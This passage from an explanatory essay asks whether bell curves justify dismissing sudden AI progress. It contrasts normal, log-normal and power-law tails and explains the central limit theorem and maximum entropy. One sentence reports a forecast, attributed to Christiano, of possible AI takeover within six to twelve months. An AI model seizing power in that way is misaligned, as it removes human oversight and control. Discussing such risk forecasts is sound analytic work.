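# Are bell curves a reliable default? Normal and heavy-tailed distributions in nature, people and technology, and what they imply for sudden change in AI

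## The argument from bell curves and the terms it needs

In a normal distribution, also called a bell curve or Gaussian distribution, most values lie near the average, and values become rapidly rarer farther from it on either side. The heights of adults of one sex follow this distribution closely, as do the errors in many kinds of measurement. Because it fits so many data sets, people often assume that any quantity follows it until evidence suggests otherwise. Some apply this assumption to technology and infer that very large, sudden advances in artificial intelligence are too improbable to worry about.

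Written out in full, the inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most quantities in nature, in people and in technology follow a normal distribution.
2. The steps by which AI progresses are a quantity of this kind.
3. Quantities that follow a normal distribution almost never take extreme values.
4. So a forecaster can dismiss a sudden leap in AI.

This argument is a reconstruction from parts that different people assert, and its four lines rarely, if ever, appear together in print. The claim about nature is the easiest to find. Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere* opens with "No matter where you look, a bell curve is close by", and gives as examples backyard rainfall, guesses at the number of jelly beans in a jar, women's heights, men's weights, SAT scores and marathon times. Rain is a doubtful example because most showers leave a little water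 and a few leave a great deal, so hydrologists usually fit lopsided curves to it. The article also explains that the mathematics requires many independent contributions and that outliers sometimes matter more than the average.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* comes closest to making the whole argument. This newsletter essay is aimed at people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at a few percent, and it disputes the intuition that once some disaster has happened, a vastly larger one must have at least a 1 percent chance. It points out that the chance of 20 coins all landing heads is below one in a million, and for 40 coins it is below one in a trillion. It argues that probabilities in large systems, even very complex ones, often end up near 0 or 1 in the same way, so a near-zero chance of catastrophe can be reasonable. In support, it claims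 that past industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns. The essay doesn't use a bell curve, but its reasoning is similar and has the same weakness, which is that it depends on independence. The coin figures hold only because no coin affects any other, and if the 40 coins were glued into one sheet, all facing the same way, they would all land heads half the time.

Prominent sceptics reach a similar conclusion with other arguments. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has for some time predicted that even complete automation of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no discontinuity, because people would still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would be a bottleneck. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to mean ordinary, as electricity and the internet are ordinary,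 and not to refer to the normal distribution. Refuting the argument from bell curves would not refute the prediction or the essay.

### Distributions and their tails

A distribution describes how often a quantity takes each of its values. If you toss 100 fair coins many times and count the heads each time, the possible counts and the share of trials that produce each one form a distribution. Its mean, or average, is 50. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around the mean, is 5, and about seven in ten counts fall from 45 to 55. The tails are the parts of the distribution far from the centre, where the extreme values lie. A count of 20 heads is six standard deviations below the mean, and a count that low occurs less than once in a billion trials.

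These counts come very close to a normal distribution, a symmetric curve defined completely by its mean and standard deviation. Human height is the standard everyday example, and Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses it to illustrate a quantity with a typical size. American men cluster around 180 cm, and the tallest and shortest men on record, at 272 cm and 57 cm, differ by a factor of only 4.8.

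A positive quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. This happens when many independent factors multiply, whereas a normal distribution arises when many independent influences add. Suppose a coin is tossed 100 times, and a sum that starts at $100 is multiplied by 1.1 for every head and divided by 1.1 for every tail. Fifty heads leave exactly $100. Sixty heads leave about $673 and seventy about $4,500, while forty leave about $15 and thirty about $2. The number of heads is spread evenly around 50, but the amounts of money bunch near zero and extend far upward. Newman gives the abundance of North American bird species as a natural example, since it spans more than five orders of magnitude and is probably log-normal.

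The money example also reveals a problem with the premise about AI. A step is the amount by which a measure of progress changes in one period or through one advance, so the shape of the distribution of steps depends on the measure chosen. If each year's improvement is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the factor by which the underlying quantity grows each year is log-normal. Anyone who calls the steps of AI progress "normal" therefore needs to say which scale they mean.

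A power law is a distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power of minus alpha. In symbols, for values above some minimum m,

P(X > x) = (x/m)^−α.

The exponent α is the tail index. City populations are the classic example. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, so the ratio of largest to smallest is at least 150,000, compared with 4.8 for the heights of men. For American cities above 40,000 people, Newman's fit implies a tail index of about 1.3. The exponents in Newman's tables are larger by one because they describe the density curve. With a tail index of 1.3, about one in twenty cities above a given size is more than ten times that size. This holds whether the starting size is 50,000 or 500,000, since a power law has no typical scale. Citations of scientific papers have a tail index of about 2, so only about one in 110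 papers above a given citation count has more than ten times that count. The smaller the index, the larger the share of the total held by the largest values. Newman estimates that the biggest 10 percent of American cities hold about 60 percent of the country's population.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as the tails of log-normals and power laws do. The tail of a normal distribution falls faster than an exponential.

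### How rare an extreme value is

The premise that normally distributed quantities almost never take extreme values is mathematically true. The table gives the chance that a single value lies more than a given number of standard deviations above the mean, for a normal distribution and for a power law with a tail index of 3.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal distribution | Power law, tail index 3 |
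|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 34 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 69 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 198 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 1,049 |

The power-law column follows from Newman's formulas. With a tail index of 3, the mean is 1.5 times the minimum value and the standard deviation is about 0.87 times the minimum. A value ten standard deviations above the mean is therefore about 10.2 times the minimum. The probability of a value at least that large is 10.2 to the power of minus 3, or roughly one in a thousand.

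If a technology advances by one step a month, a step of five standard deviations occurs about once in 290,000 years under the normal distribution and about once in 16 years under the power law. Steps of two standard deviations are almost equally common under both, so an observer could learn very little about which distribution applies from a few years of unremarkable monthly steps.

A tail index of 3 is also relatively mild. All twelve quantities for which Newman reports a fitted power law, from word frequencies to the intensity of wars, have a lower index, and so a heavier tail. For eight of them the index is below 2, which makes the standard deviation infinite, so the value computed from a sample tends to keep growing as more data arrive. Describing an event as "so many standard deviations out" therefore assumes that the tail is fairly thin.

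The most notorious misuses of the normal distribution come from finance. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, and Nassim Taleb, a former trader, writes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that at least two of its partners called the loss a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations, to argue that nobody could fairly blame them. Taleb replies that such a loss is practically impossible under a normal distribution but has a 1 in 203 chance under a Student t distribution of the same scale with a tail index of 2, which looks like a bell in the middle but has power-law tails. Someone who initially gave the heavy-tailed distribution only a one in ten billion chance of being right would, after a single loss of that size, have to favour it by tens of billions to one.

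*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2011) examines an even larger claim from the credit crisis of 2007, that banks such as Goldman Sachs had experienced 25-sigma events. Press reports translated this as once in 100,000 years, but under a normal distribution the expected wait is about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, which is too long for bad luck to explain the losses. The losses came from some other distribution, so the calculation from the normal tail, though correct, did not apply to them. Likewise, the rarity of extreme values in a normal distribution is relevant to AI only to the extent that the argument's first two premises are true.

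The lower rows also call for caution because real data may not follow a normal distribution that far from the mean. Particle physicists traditionally require a result of five standard deviations before they announce a discovery, and *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) reports that statisticians are very sceptical of this rule because real quantities seldom match a textbook distribution at such extremes. Physicists can answer that their event counts often do follow a known law, but few other fields can say the same. Even height departs from a normal distribution at the extremes. If the standard deviation is around 7 cm, a man of 272 cm is about 13 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution would not be expected to produce one such man among all the people who have ever lived. One did exist because a pituitary disorder kept him growing, adding a single large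 cause to the many small ones that set ordinary heights.

### Jumps and accelerations

"Sudden change" can mean two things, and the argument from bell curves bears on them very differently. One is a jump, or discontinuity, which is a single step equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. For example, it counts a 2007 jump in the ratings of chess programs as a bit over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years appear to be rare in technology generally, and AI Impacts had verified around five when the paper was written. This argument against expecting jumps is based on counting past ones and doesn't depend on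 a bell curve.

An acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress. If each month brings 5 percent more progress than the month before, the change from one month to the next is small, but after five years progress is almost 19 times as fast as it was at the start. The LessWrong post *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* counts growth as smooth even when its rate steadily climbs. AI Impacts likewise holds that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. It adds that a fast enough loop would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

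Most of the current dramatic forecasts are of this second kind. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a runaway loop that begins when AI systems speed up AI research. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises the outlook of many people in AI safety: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the world may then see a century of technological progress in a decade. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made one of the best-known cases that AI progress would be continuous, but continuous progress can still be fast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports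 that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months.

The premises about bell curves concern the size of individual steps, so at most they count against jumps. To count against accelerations too, the argument would also need the premise that the distribution of steps stays the same as AI improves.

### Four defaults

The claim that most things follow a bell curve rests on a choice of default, the distribution to assume for a quantity before studying it. Defenders of the normal distribution point out that many quantities are sums of small independent influences, and the central limit theorem shows that such sums are approximately normal. Others reply that influences in living things and economies more often multiply, which makes the log-normal distribution a better default. Taleb and like-minded writers hold that the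 quantities with the most at stake, such as fortunes, wars and market losses, have heavy tails, especially power-law tails, even if heights do not. Still others would assume no distribution until they know the mechanism that generates the quantity.

Part of the disagreement is about whether measurements of human ability and achievement show the narrow spread of heights or something closer to the spread of city sizes. Another part is about whether technical progress accumulates from many small improvements or comes mostly from a few large ones, a property that the economist Robin Hanson calls lumpiness. The remaining question is whether the shape of a distribution has any bearing on the speed of change. Someone could grant that every step in AI is a draw from a normal distribution and still expect an explosive decade if the mean of that distribution is rising.

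## The case for the normal distribution as the default

Two arguments support the normal distribution as a default. The first is based on the central limit theorem and applies to quantities that are sums of many small influences. The second is based on maximum entropy and applies when someone knows only the mean and standard deviation of a quantity, because treating the quantity as normal then assumes the least about it. Both arguments are much stronger near the centre of a distribution than far out in its tails.

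### From coin tosses to a law of nature

Abraham de Moivre found the normal curve in 1733 while working out how often a run of coin tosses gives each number of heads. Little came of it for decades, according to the physicist E. T. Jaynes in *The central, Gaussian or normal distribution*, a chapter of his 2003 probability textbook. Astronomers needed a way to combine measurements that disagreed, but even Leonhard Euler, faced in 1749 with 75 observations of Jupiter and Saturn, thought that combining them would multiply their errors, overlooking that errors in opposite directions cancel. In 1809 Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that the normal curve is the only distribution of errors for which the average of several measurements is always the value that makes those measurements most probable. Pierre-Simon Laplace immediately recognized the importance of this result and published the central limit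 theorem the following year.

The curve had mostly described games of chance and measurement errors until 1835, when the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet began applying it to people. Jaynes argues that Quetelet was wrong to take a normal distribution as proof that a population was homogeneous, and wrong to take any other shape as a sign that several populations had been mixed. The second mistake makes it very hard to refute the claim that everything is normal, because any exception can be explained as a mixture of normal distributions, and many different mixtures will fit the same data.

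Francis Galton corrected the first mistake in the 1880s by showing that a mixture of groups can itself be normal. *The Common Patterns of Nature* (Frank, 2009) quotes him calling the curve "the supreme law of unreason". He said it appears whenever someone sorts a large sample of chaotic elements by size. Karl Pearson said he had introduced the name "normal" and admitted that it makes every other distribution sound abnormal.

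People still claim that the normal distribution is the default. In Quanta Magazine's March 2026 explainer on bell curves, the biostatistician Daniela Witten argues that a normal distribution results wherever there is "an average under the hood" that takes in enough things. Her argument is serious, though test scores are a weak example of it because testing companies scale them.

Big Think's *Ask Ethan* makes a broader claim, that "practically anything that you measure" will follow the curve if the sample is large enough. This misunderstands the theorem. If you roll one die a million times, each face comes up about a sixth of the time, so the distribution is flat. You get a bell only by tallying totals or averages, each taken over many rolls. Similarly, surveying a million incomes shows their distribution more accurately but doesn't make it more normal. The theorem supports a normal default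 for heights or incomes only if each height or income is already the sum of many effects, and the philosopher Aidan Lyon doubts that this is the case as often as people suppose.

### The central limit theorem

Let X₁, X₂, … be independent draws from a single distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation). Let Sₙ be the sum of the first n draws, and define

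Zₙ = (Sₙ − nμ) / (σ√n).

By the theorem, as n grows, P(Zₙ ≤ x) approaches Φ(x) for every x, where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most x. The limit does not depend on the shape of the original distribution, which could be flat, lopsided or two-humped.

The √n reflects the cancelling of errors, which Euler missed. In Jaynes's example, you add 100 numbers, each rounded to the nearest whole unit. Each rounding error is at most half a unit, so the total could be wrong by up to 50 units. But some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the total is wrong by more than 10 units in fewer than one sum in a thousand.

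It is less obvious why the original shape disappears. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Central Limit Theorem(s)* (2024), gives a short derivation that uses cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are compared with those of a normal distribution. They are the coefficients κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … in the expansion

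log E[e^(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24 + …

where E means the average over the distribution. The derivation has three steps:

1. For independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Cumulants therefore add, and each cumulant of Sₙ is n times the cumulant of a single draw.
2. Dividing a quantity by σ√n divides its second cumulant by σ²n, its third by σ³n^(3/2), and in general its kth by σᵏn^(k/2).
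3. Beyond the mean, which the subtraction of nμ has set to zero, the kth cumulant of Zₙ is therefore κₖ/σᵏ times n^(1−k/2).

For k = 2 this is exactly 1, whatever n is. The third cumulant shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the fourth in proportion to 1/n, and the later ones faster still. In the limit only t²/2 remains, which is the expansion for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The waiting times between phone calls that arrive at random, for example, are very lopsided. When scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, they have a third cumulant of 2 and a fourth of 6. For the standardised sum of 100 such waits, these fall to 0.2 and 0.06.

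Shalizi points out that the derivation is not fully rigorous. Cumulants don't quite determine a distribution, and the average of e^(tX) has to be finite. For a heavy-tailed quantity, that average is infinite for every positive t, because e^(tx) grows faster than the tail falls. A rigorous proof replaces e^(tX) with a function that stays bounded, and then finite variance is enough. The theorem therefore covers sums of log-normal quantities, and of power-law quantities with a tail index above 2, although the sums may need very many terms before they look normal.

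### When many influences are not enough

Genes, meals and childhood illnesses don't all come from one distribution, so the textbook version of the theorem doesn't apply directly to height. Jarl Lindeberg proved a more general version in 1922. The influences must still be independent and have finite variances, but they can otherwise differ. If the jth influence has mean μⱼ, and sₙ is the standard deviation of the whole sum, Lindeberg's condition is that for every positive ε,

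(1/sₙ²) × Σ E[(Xⱼ − μⱼ)², counted only when |Xⱼ − μⱼ| > εsₙ] → 0.

The condition concerns occasions when a single influence differs from its own mean by more than a chosen small fraction of the total's standard deviation, say 1 percent. The share of the total variance that comes from those occasions must shrink towards zero as the number of influences grows. According to lecture notes from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, William Feller proved in 1935 that the condition is also necessary, provided that no single influence keeps a fixed share of the variance.

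People usually summarise the condition as "no single factor dominates". Frank puts it in terms of variances, saying that the sum becomes normal as long as no single variance dominates the average variance. That is easy to remember but slightly too weak, as a counterexample in lecture notes by the statistician Quan Zhou shows. Every influence in it has mean 0 and variance 1, so none dominates. But the kth influence occasionally takes the value k or −k, and these rare values supply a fixed share of its variance, say half. They become rare so quickly that the expected number of them among all the influences after the tenth is about 0.05, even though the series is infinite. The sum therefore settles into a normal curve with only half of the true variance, and an observer who saw that curve could not tell that rare jumps accounted for the other half.

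In Shalizi's more general version of the central limit theorem, the influences can be correlated as long as the number of effectively independent contributions keeps growing. A shared cause can prevent that growth. If 1,000 influences all have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of 0.1, their average varies about as much as the average of ten independent influences, and adding another million would barely reduce that variation.

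Jaynes, a keen defender of the normal distribution, gives an economic example. Decisions by separate households to buy a car or open a savings account should average out to small fluctuations in the economy. But with the same number of households, a month of bad weather or a 1 percent change in interest rates can lead many of them to make the same decision at once, and the resulting swing in the economy can then influence further decisions.

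### Where the fit is good

The velocities of gas molecules are probably the best example of a normal distribution. The reasoning began with John Herschel, who in 1850 considered errors in measuring the position of a star. He assumed that the east–west error is independent of the north–south error and that errors of a given size are equally likely in every direction. The first assumption means that the probability of a pair of errors x and y is a product, f(x)f(y), and the second means that it depends only on x² + y², the squared distance from the true position. Its logarithm, log f(x) + log f(y), must then also depend only on x² + y². This is possible only if log f(x) is a constant minus a multiple of x², which makes f a normal curve.

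In 1860, James Clerk Maxwell applied the same argument in three dimensions to show that a molecule's velocity along any one direction is normally distributed. Its speed, which combines all three directions and can't fall below zero, has a lopsided distribution, so even here, whether the distribution is a bell curve depends on which quantity one measures.

Electrical noise is almost as good an example of the normal distribution. Before 1941, engineers had tried and failed to identify the source of noise in a circuit from the pattern of its voltages, because noise from vacuum tubes, neon signs and resistors all looked alike. The engineer Vernon Landon explained that noise from each source is the sum of a huge number of tiny independent pulses, and that this sum has the same normal shape whatever the individual pulses are like.

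Galton found that the heights of English men fitted a normal curve fairly well, with a mean of 68.1 inches and a standard deviation of 2.6 inches. In Quanta Magazine, the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal attributes this shape to the sum of many small effects, such as parents' heights, genes and nutrition. These effects are not really independent, since a father's height and his child's genes are closely related, but there are enough other influences that the sum is still close to normal.

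The restriction to one sex matters because men are taller on average, so the heights of men and women together form a wider curve with a flattened top. In Galton's data, the average man was about 1.08 times as tall as the average woman, a gap of roughly five inches.

Galton also wanted to know why the spread of heights doesn't increase with every generation, given that children of the same parents differ. In data on 928 adult children of 205 couples, he found that the children of tall parents were tall, but less so than their parents. This pull towards the mean offsets the new variation in each generation, so the bell curve stays the same.

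Measurement error is the original case, but a less secure one. Jaynes recalls an after-dinner speech in the 1950s in which Feller denounced the practice of assuming normal errors because recorded errors almost never follow the curve. Jaynes does not dispute Feller's facts, but he defends the practice with the second argument, from maximum entropy.

### How close the approximation is, and where

The central limit theorem describes a limit, and no real quantity is the sum of infinitely many influences. The Berry–Esseen theorem gives the largest possible error for a finite sum. For independent draws from one distribution,

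|P(Zₙ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Cβ/√n for every x,

where β is the average of |X − μ|³ divided by σ³ and C is a constant that works for every distribution. Vershynin (2026), in *Two Friendly Proofs of the Berry-Esseen Theorem*, proves a version for influences that differ from one another. The best value of C that anyone has proved for every n is 0.4690, which the reference page *The Berry–Esseen constant* credits to Irina Shevtsova in 2013. Carl-Gustav Esseen had shown in 1956 that C can't be smaller than about 0.4097. He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, proved that 0.4097 is enough once n is large, but their proof guarantees this only for n above 2e^(10¹⁷), so 0.4690 is the figure to use for realistic sums.

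For 100 tosses of a fair coin, β is 1 and √n is 10, so the error is at most 0.047. The true maximum is 0.040, at the centre, where the chance of 50 heads or fewer is 0.540 and the normal curve gives 0.500. That is a good approximation for most purposes, even though there are only 100 tosses and the distribution of a single toss looks nothing like a bell curve. The error falls slowly, though, and cutting the bound to a tenth takes 100 times as many tosses.

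The normal approximation is much worse when the influences are lopsided. If each of 100 independent events has a 1 percent chance of happening, β is about 9.9 and the error bound is 0.46, which is nearly useless. The chance that at most one event happens is 0.74, but the normal curve gives 0.50.

The bound is also almost useless in the tail, because it limits the absolute error and tail probabilities are tiny. The explainer in Quanta Magazine illustrates this unintentionally. In its example, a stranger in a coffeehouse bets that you can't get 45 heads in 100 tosses of his coin. You get only 20, and the explainer gives the chance of a result that bad with a fair coin as 0.15 percent. But 99.7 percent of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean, a rule stated for example in Princeton University's *Appendix C*, so 0.15 percent is the chance of falling more than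 three standard deviations below the mean. Here that means getting fewer than 35 heads.

A count of 20 heads is six standard deviations below the mean. The exact chance of a count that low is 5.6 in 10 billion, so the printed figure is about 2.7 million times too high. The result is still a reason to suspect the coin, and a much stronger one than the explainer suggests.

This mistake is easy to make because few people sense how fast a normal tail falls. A value at least six standard deviations from the mean is about 1.4 million times less likely than one at least three standard deviations away.

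The Berry–Esseen bound of 0.047 is more than 80 million times the true chance of 20 heads or fewer. As far as the bound is concerned, the chance could be zero or 4 percent. The exact figures show what actually happens:

| Heads in 100 tosses | Standard deviations below the mean | Exact chance | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | 2 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 44 |
| 30 or fewer | 4 | 1 in 25,500 | 1 in 31,600 |
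| 20 or fewer | 6 | 1 in 1.8 billion | 1 in 1.0 billion |
| 10 or fewer | 8 | 1 in 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ |

For the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, the normal curve is wrong by about a fifth out to four standard deviations, and by a factor of almost ten million at ten. Shalizi explains this with large deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with such remote outcomes. The chance that the share of heads in n tosses is near x behaves like e^(−nJ(x)), where J is zero at the most likely share and rises on both sides. Close to its lowest point, J looks like a parabola, and a parabola in the exponent gives a normal curve. Farther out, J no longer matches the parabola. For zero heads in 100 tosses, nJ is 69.3, while the parabola gives 50.

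With coins the error is on the safe side, because the number of heads in 100 tosses can't go below 0 or above 100, and its true tail is thinner than the normal one. In other cases the normal curve understates the chance of extreme results. In the earlier example, phone calls arrive at random at an average of one a minute. The waits between them aren't heavy-tailed, and they satisfy every condition of the theorem. The hundredth call comes after 100 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The normal curve gives a chance of one in a billion that it takes more than 160 minutes, but the true chance is about one in seven million, nearly 150 times as high.

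### What to assume when you know very little

The argument from maximum entropy doesn't require a quantity to be a sum of anything. Entropy measures how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. For a distribution with density p it is

H = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy,

which Frank explains as the average surprise of an observation, since −log p is large when an outcome is improbable. The recommendation is to write down what you know about a quantity and then choose, from all the distributions that fit, the one with the highest entropy. Any other choice would build in a pattern for which you have no evidence.

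Suppose you know only the mean μ and the variance σ². Maximising H under those two constraints makes log p a constant minus λ(y − μ)², and so

p(y) = k e^(−λ(y − μ)²).

The total probability must be 1 and the variance must be σ², so λ is 1/(2σ²) and k is 1/(σ√(2π)), which gives the normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, its entropy is 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a flat distribution and 1.00 for the waiting times. Jaynes regards the central limit theorem as an instance of the same principle. Adding independent influences gradually erases the details of their distributions, but the variance of the total remains the sum of their variances. A process that discards information but keeps the variance leads towards the normal curve.

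This is also how Jaynes answers Feller. A physicist usually knows the typical size of the noise in an instrument, often from its temperature, and nothing else. A normal distribution represents that knowledge without assuming more, even if the recorded errors would follow some other distribution. Assuming normal errors also works well. It leads the physicist to estimate the true value by averaging the measurements, and that estimate is wrong by exactly the average of the actual errors, whatever their distribution. In Jaynes's phrase, the frequencies "are made irrelevant to the inference". He would use another distribution only when more is known, such as a hard upper limit on rounding errors.

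This is a strong defence of the normal distribution for estimating a fixed quantity from noisy data, but it doesn't carry over to forecasting extremes, where the question is how often they occur. If we know only the mean and standard deviation, the chance that a value lies six or more standard deviations above the mean could be as high as 1 in 37. The normal distribution, which is the maximum-entropy choice, puts that chance at one in a billion. Using it means assuming the least overall, but it also means assuming a very specific probability for extreme values without any evidence about them.

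The result also depends on which facts you start from. Frank shows that if all you know about a positive quantity is its mean, the same method gives an exponential distribution, and if all you know is its minimum and the average of its logarithm, it gives a power law. So the method can't establish the normal distribution as the right default without a separate argument that the mean and variance are the right things to hold fixed. Shalizi responds "So what?" to the whole argument in his list of reasons to expect normal fluctuations.

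Jaynes's own advice further weakens the case for thin tails. He warns that it can be "dangerous folly" to assume a value for the standard deviation without knowing it, and he recommends averaging over all the values it might reasonably have. With ten past observations and the usual uninformative assumptions, this averaging predicts that the next value will follow a Student t distribution with a tail index of 9 instead of a normal distribution. The chance that the next value lies at least six sample standard deviations above the sample mean is then about one in 7,000.

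## The case that factors multiply and the log-normal is the better default

The central limit theorem applies to sums, but many influences in nature multiply. A colony of bacteria doubles with each round of division, and the speed of a simple chemical reaction depends on the product of the concentrations of the reacting molecules. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, argue that effects multiply far more often than they add. They recommend the log-normal distribution as the first choice for original measurements, unless a field has good reasons to use another.

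The biologist Eckhard Limpert and the statistician Werner Stahel had made the same case ten years earlier with the mathematician Markus Abbt, using two ordinary dice. If you add the two numbers, the totals run from 2 to 12, or 7 plus or minus 5, and are distributed symmetrically. If you multiply them, the products run from 1 to 36, or 6 multiplied or divided by 6, and are lopsided, with 28 of the 36 equally likely rolls giving 18 or less. Two dice are too few to produce a normal or log-normal distribution, but the difference in shape is already visible.

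### The multiplicative central limit theorem

Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ be independent positive quantities drawn from one distribution, and let Pₙ be their product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Pₙ = ln X₁ + ln X₂ + … + ln Xₙ.

If each logarithm has mean a and finite variance b², then by the central limit theorem their sum is approximately normal for large n, with mean na and standard deviation b√n, so Pₙ is approximately log-normal. The conditions are the same as for sums, but they apply to the logarithms. None of the factors may be zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

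Suppose a bacterial culture typically reaches a million cells. One extra round of division gives two million and one fewer gives 500,000, so good luck adds a million cells while equally bad luck removes only half a million.

The log-normal approximates products poorly in the tails, as the normal does sums, but the consequences are worse for products. Suppose each of 100 independent factors is equally likely to double or halve a quantity. The log-normal describes the middle of the resulting distribution well but overstates the mean. Each factor averages 1.25, so the true mean is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 4.9 billion, times the starting value, while the mean of the matching log-normal is about 27 billion times. The true mean depends mostly on outcomes with around 80 doublings, six standard deviations above the expected 50, where the normal approximation to the logarithm is inaccurate.

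### Spread as a factor

The natural way to describe a log-normal quantity is by its median, m, and its multiplicative standard deviation, s, which is e raised to the standard deviation of the values' natural logarithms. About 68 percent of values lie between m/s and m × s, and about 95 percent between m/s² and m × s².

One of Limpert and Stahel's examples is a published set of insulin concentrations in rats, with a mean of 296 picomoles per litre and a standard deviation of 172. A normal distribution with those figures would have a 95 percent range from −48 to 640, and 4 percent of the rats would have less than no insulin. The log-normal with the same mean and standard deviation can be worked out in three steps:

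1. Square the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean and add 1, which gives 1 + (172/296)² = 1.338.
2. Divide the mean by the square root of that number to get the median, 296/√1.338 = 256.
3. The logarithm of s is √(ln 1.338) = 0.539, so s is 1.71.

The 95 percent range is now 87 to 753, which is physically possible. Limpert and Stahel conservatively estimate that more than a thousand scientific papers a week describe data in a way that implies impossible negative values. They grant that many researchers know their data are lopsided and choose their statistical tests accordingly.

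The earlier survey with Abbt gathered log-normal data from geology, medicine, ecology, linguistics and other fields. Values of s ranged from about 1.1 to 33, with most between 1.4 and 3. The ranges in the last column follow from the medians and spreads.

| Quantity | Median | s | Middle 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from chickenpox infection to symptoms | 14 days | 1.14 | 11 to 18 days |
| Length of George Bernard Shaw's sentences | 24.5 words | 1.95 | 6 to 93 words |
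| Farms in England and Wales, 1989 | 37.7 hectares | 2.90 | 4.5 to 317 hectares |
| Survival after a diagnosis of cervical cancer | 14.5 months | 3.02 | 1.6 to 132 months |
| Moths caught per species in England | 17.5 | 8.66 | under 1 to 1,300 |

A collection of data sets that fit the log-normal can't show how often it fits. Better evidence came when someone asked the three to find data that fit a normal distribution but not a log-normal one. They found none among original measurements. The only examples they found were sums, differences, averages or other quantities calculated from measurements. Limpert and Stahel later added another exception, quantities that can be negative, such as angles.

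### Why height cannot decide the matter

Two data sets in the survey show how strong this evidence is. The first contains the heights of 1,052 women, and the second contains the concentration of hydroxymethylfurfural, a compound that forms as honey ages or is heated, in 1,573 honey samples. The test gives a p-value, which is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the observed one if the proposed distribution were correct. A very small p-value therefore counts against the distribution. For honey, the p-value was 0.41 for the log-normal and zero to four decimal places for the normal. For height, it was 0.74 for the log-normal and 0.75 for the normal.

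Height, the standard example of a normal distribution, fits a log-normal equally well. The two fitted curves are almost the same. The normal curve has a mean of 62.54 inches and a standard deviation of 2.38 inches, while the log-normal has a median of 62.48 inches and a multiplicative standard deviation of 1.039. Two standard deviations above the centre is 67.3 inches on the normal curve and 67.4 on the log-normal.

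A tie was likely from the start. In *Statistical power of EDF tests of normality* (1995), the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich used simulations to find how many measurements it takes to recognise log-normal data as not normal 95 percent of the time. The most powerful of the three tests he compared needed about 650 when the standard deviation was 15 percent of the mean, about 1,500 at 10 percent and far more than 2,500 at 5 percent. The standard deviation of the women's heights was 3.8 percent of the mean, so 1,052 measurements were far too few.

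Larger datasets tend to favour the log-normal, but not for every measurement. In *Variation in Nature*, Gingerich (2019) argues that biological variation is generally log-normal. He compared how well the normal and log-normal fit 14 body measurements of Indian men, divided into nearly 300 groups, mostly of 50 men from the same caste and village. In total, the log-normal fit better in both of the states he studied, with the better fit on 9 measurements in one and 10 in the other. But when he pooled the heights of 6,863 men from Maharashtra, the normal fit somewhat better. His totals combine ratios of p-values, which are not true likelihoods, so which distribution they favour is more meaningful than by how much.

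In *Life in a Lognormal World* (2023), Allen Downey, a computer scientist who writes about statistics, repeated the comparison on 93 measurements of about 6,000 American soldiers. He found that the two distributions often fit equally well, but when one fit better, it was almost always the log-normal. This is partly because a log-normal with a small spread is nearly symmetric and can closely match a normal distribution, while a normal distribution is always symmetric and so can't match a lopsided one.

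Other distributions sometimes fit better than the log-normal. In *Greatest GOAT of All Time?*, Downey expected the log-normal to describe the career batting averages of 3,438 cricketers, but it fitted slightly worse than the normal. A Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of parts, had about a seventh of the normal's error. Downey has no full explanation for why the Weibull fits so well.

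### Weight, and the argument from zero

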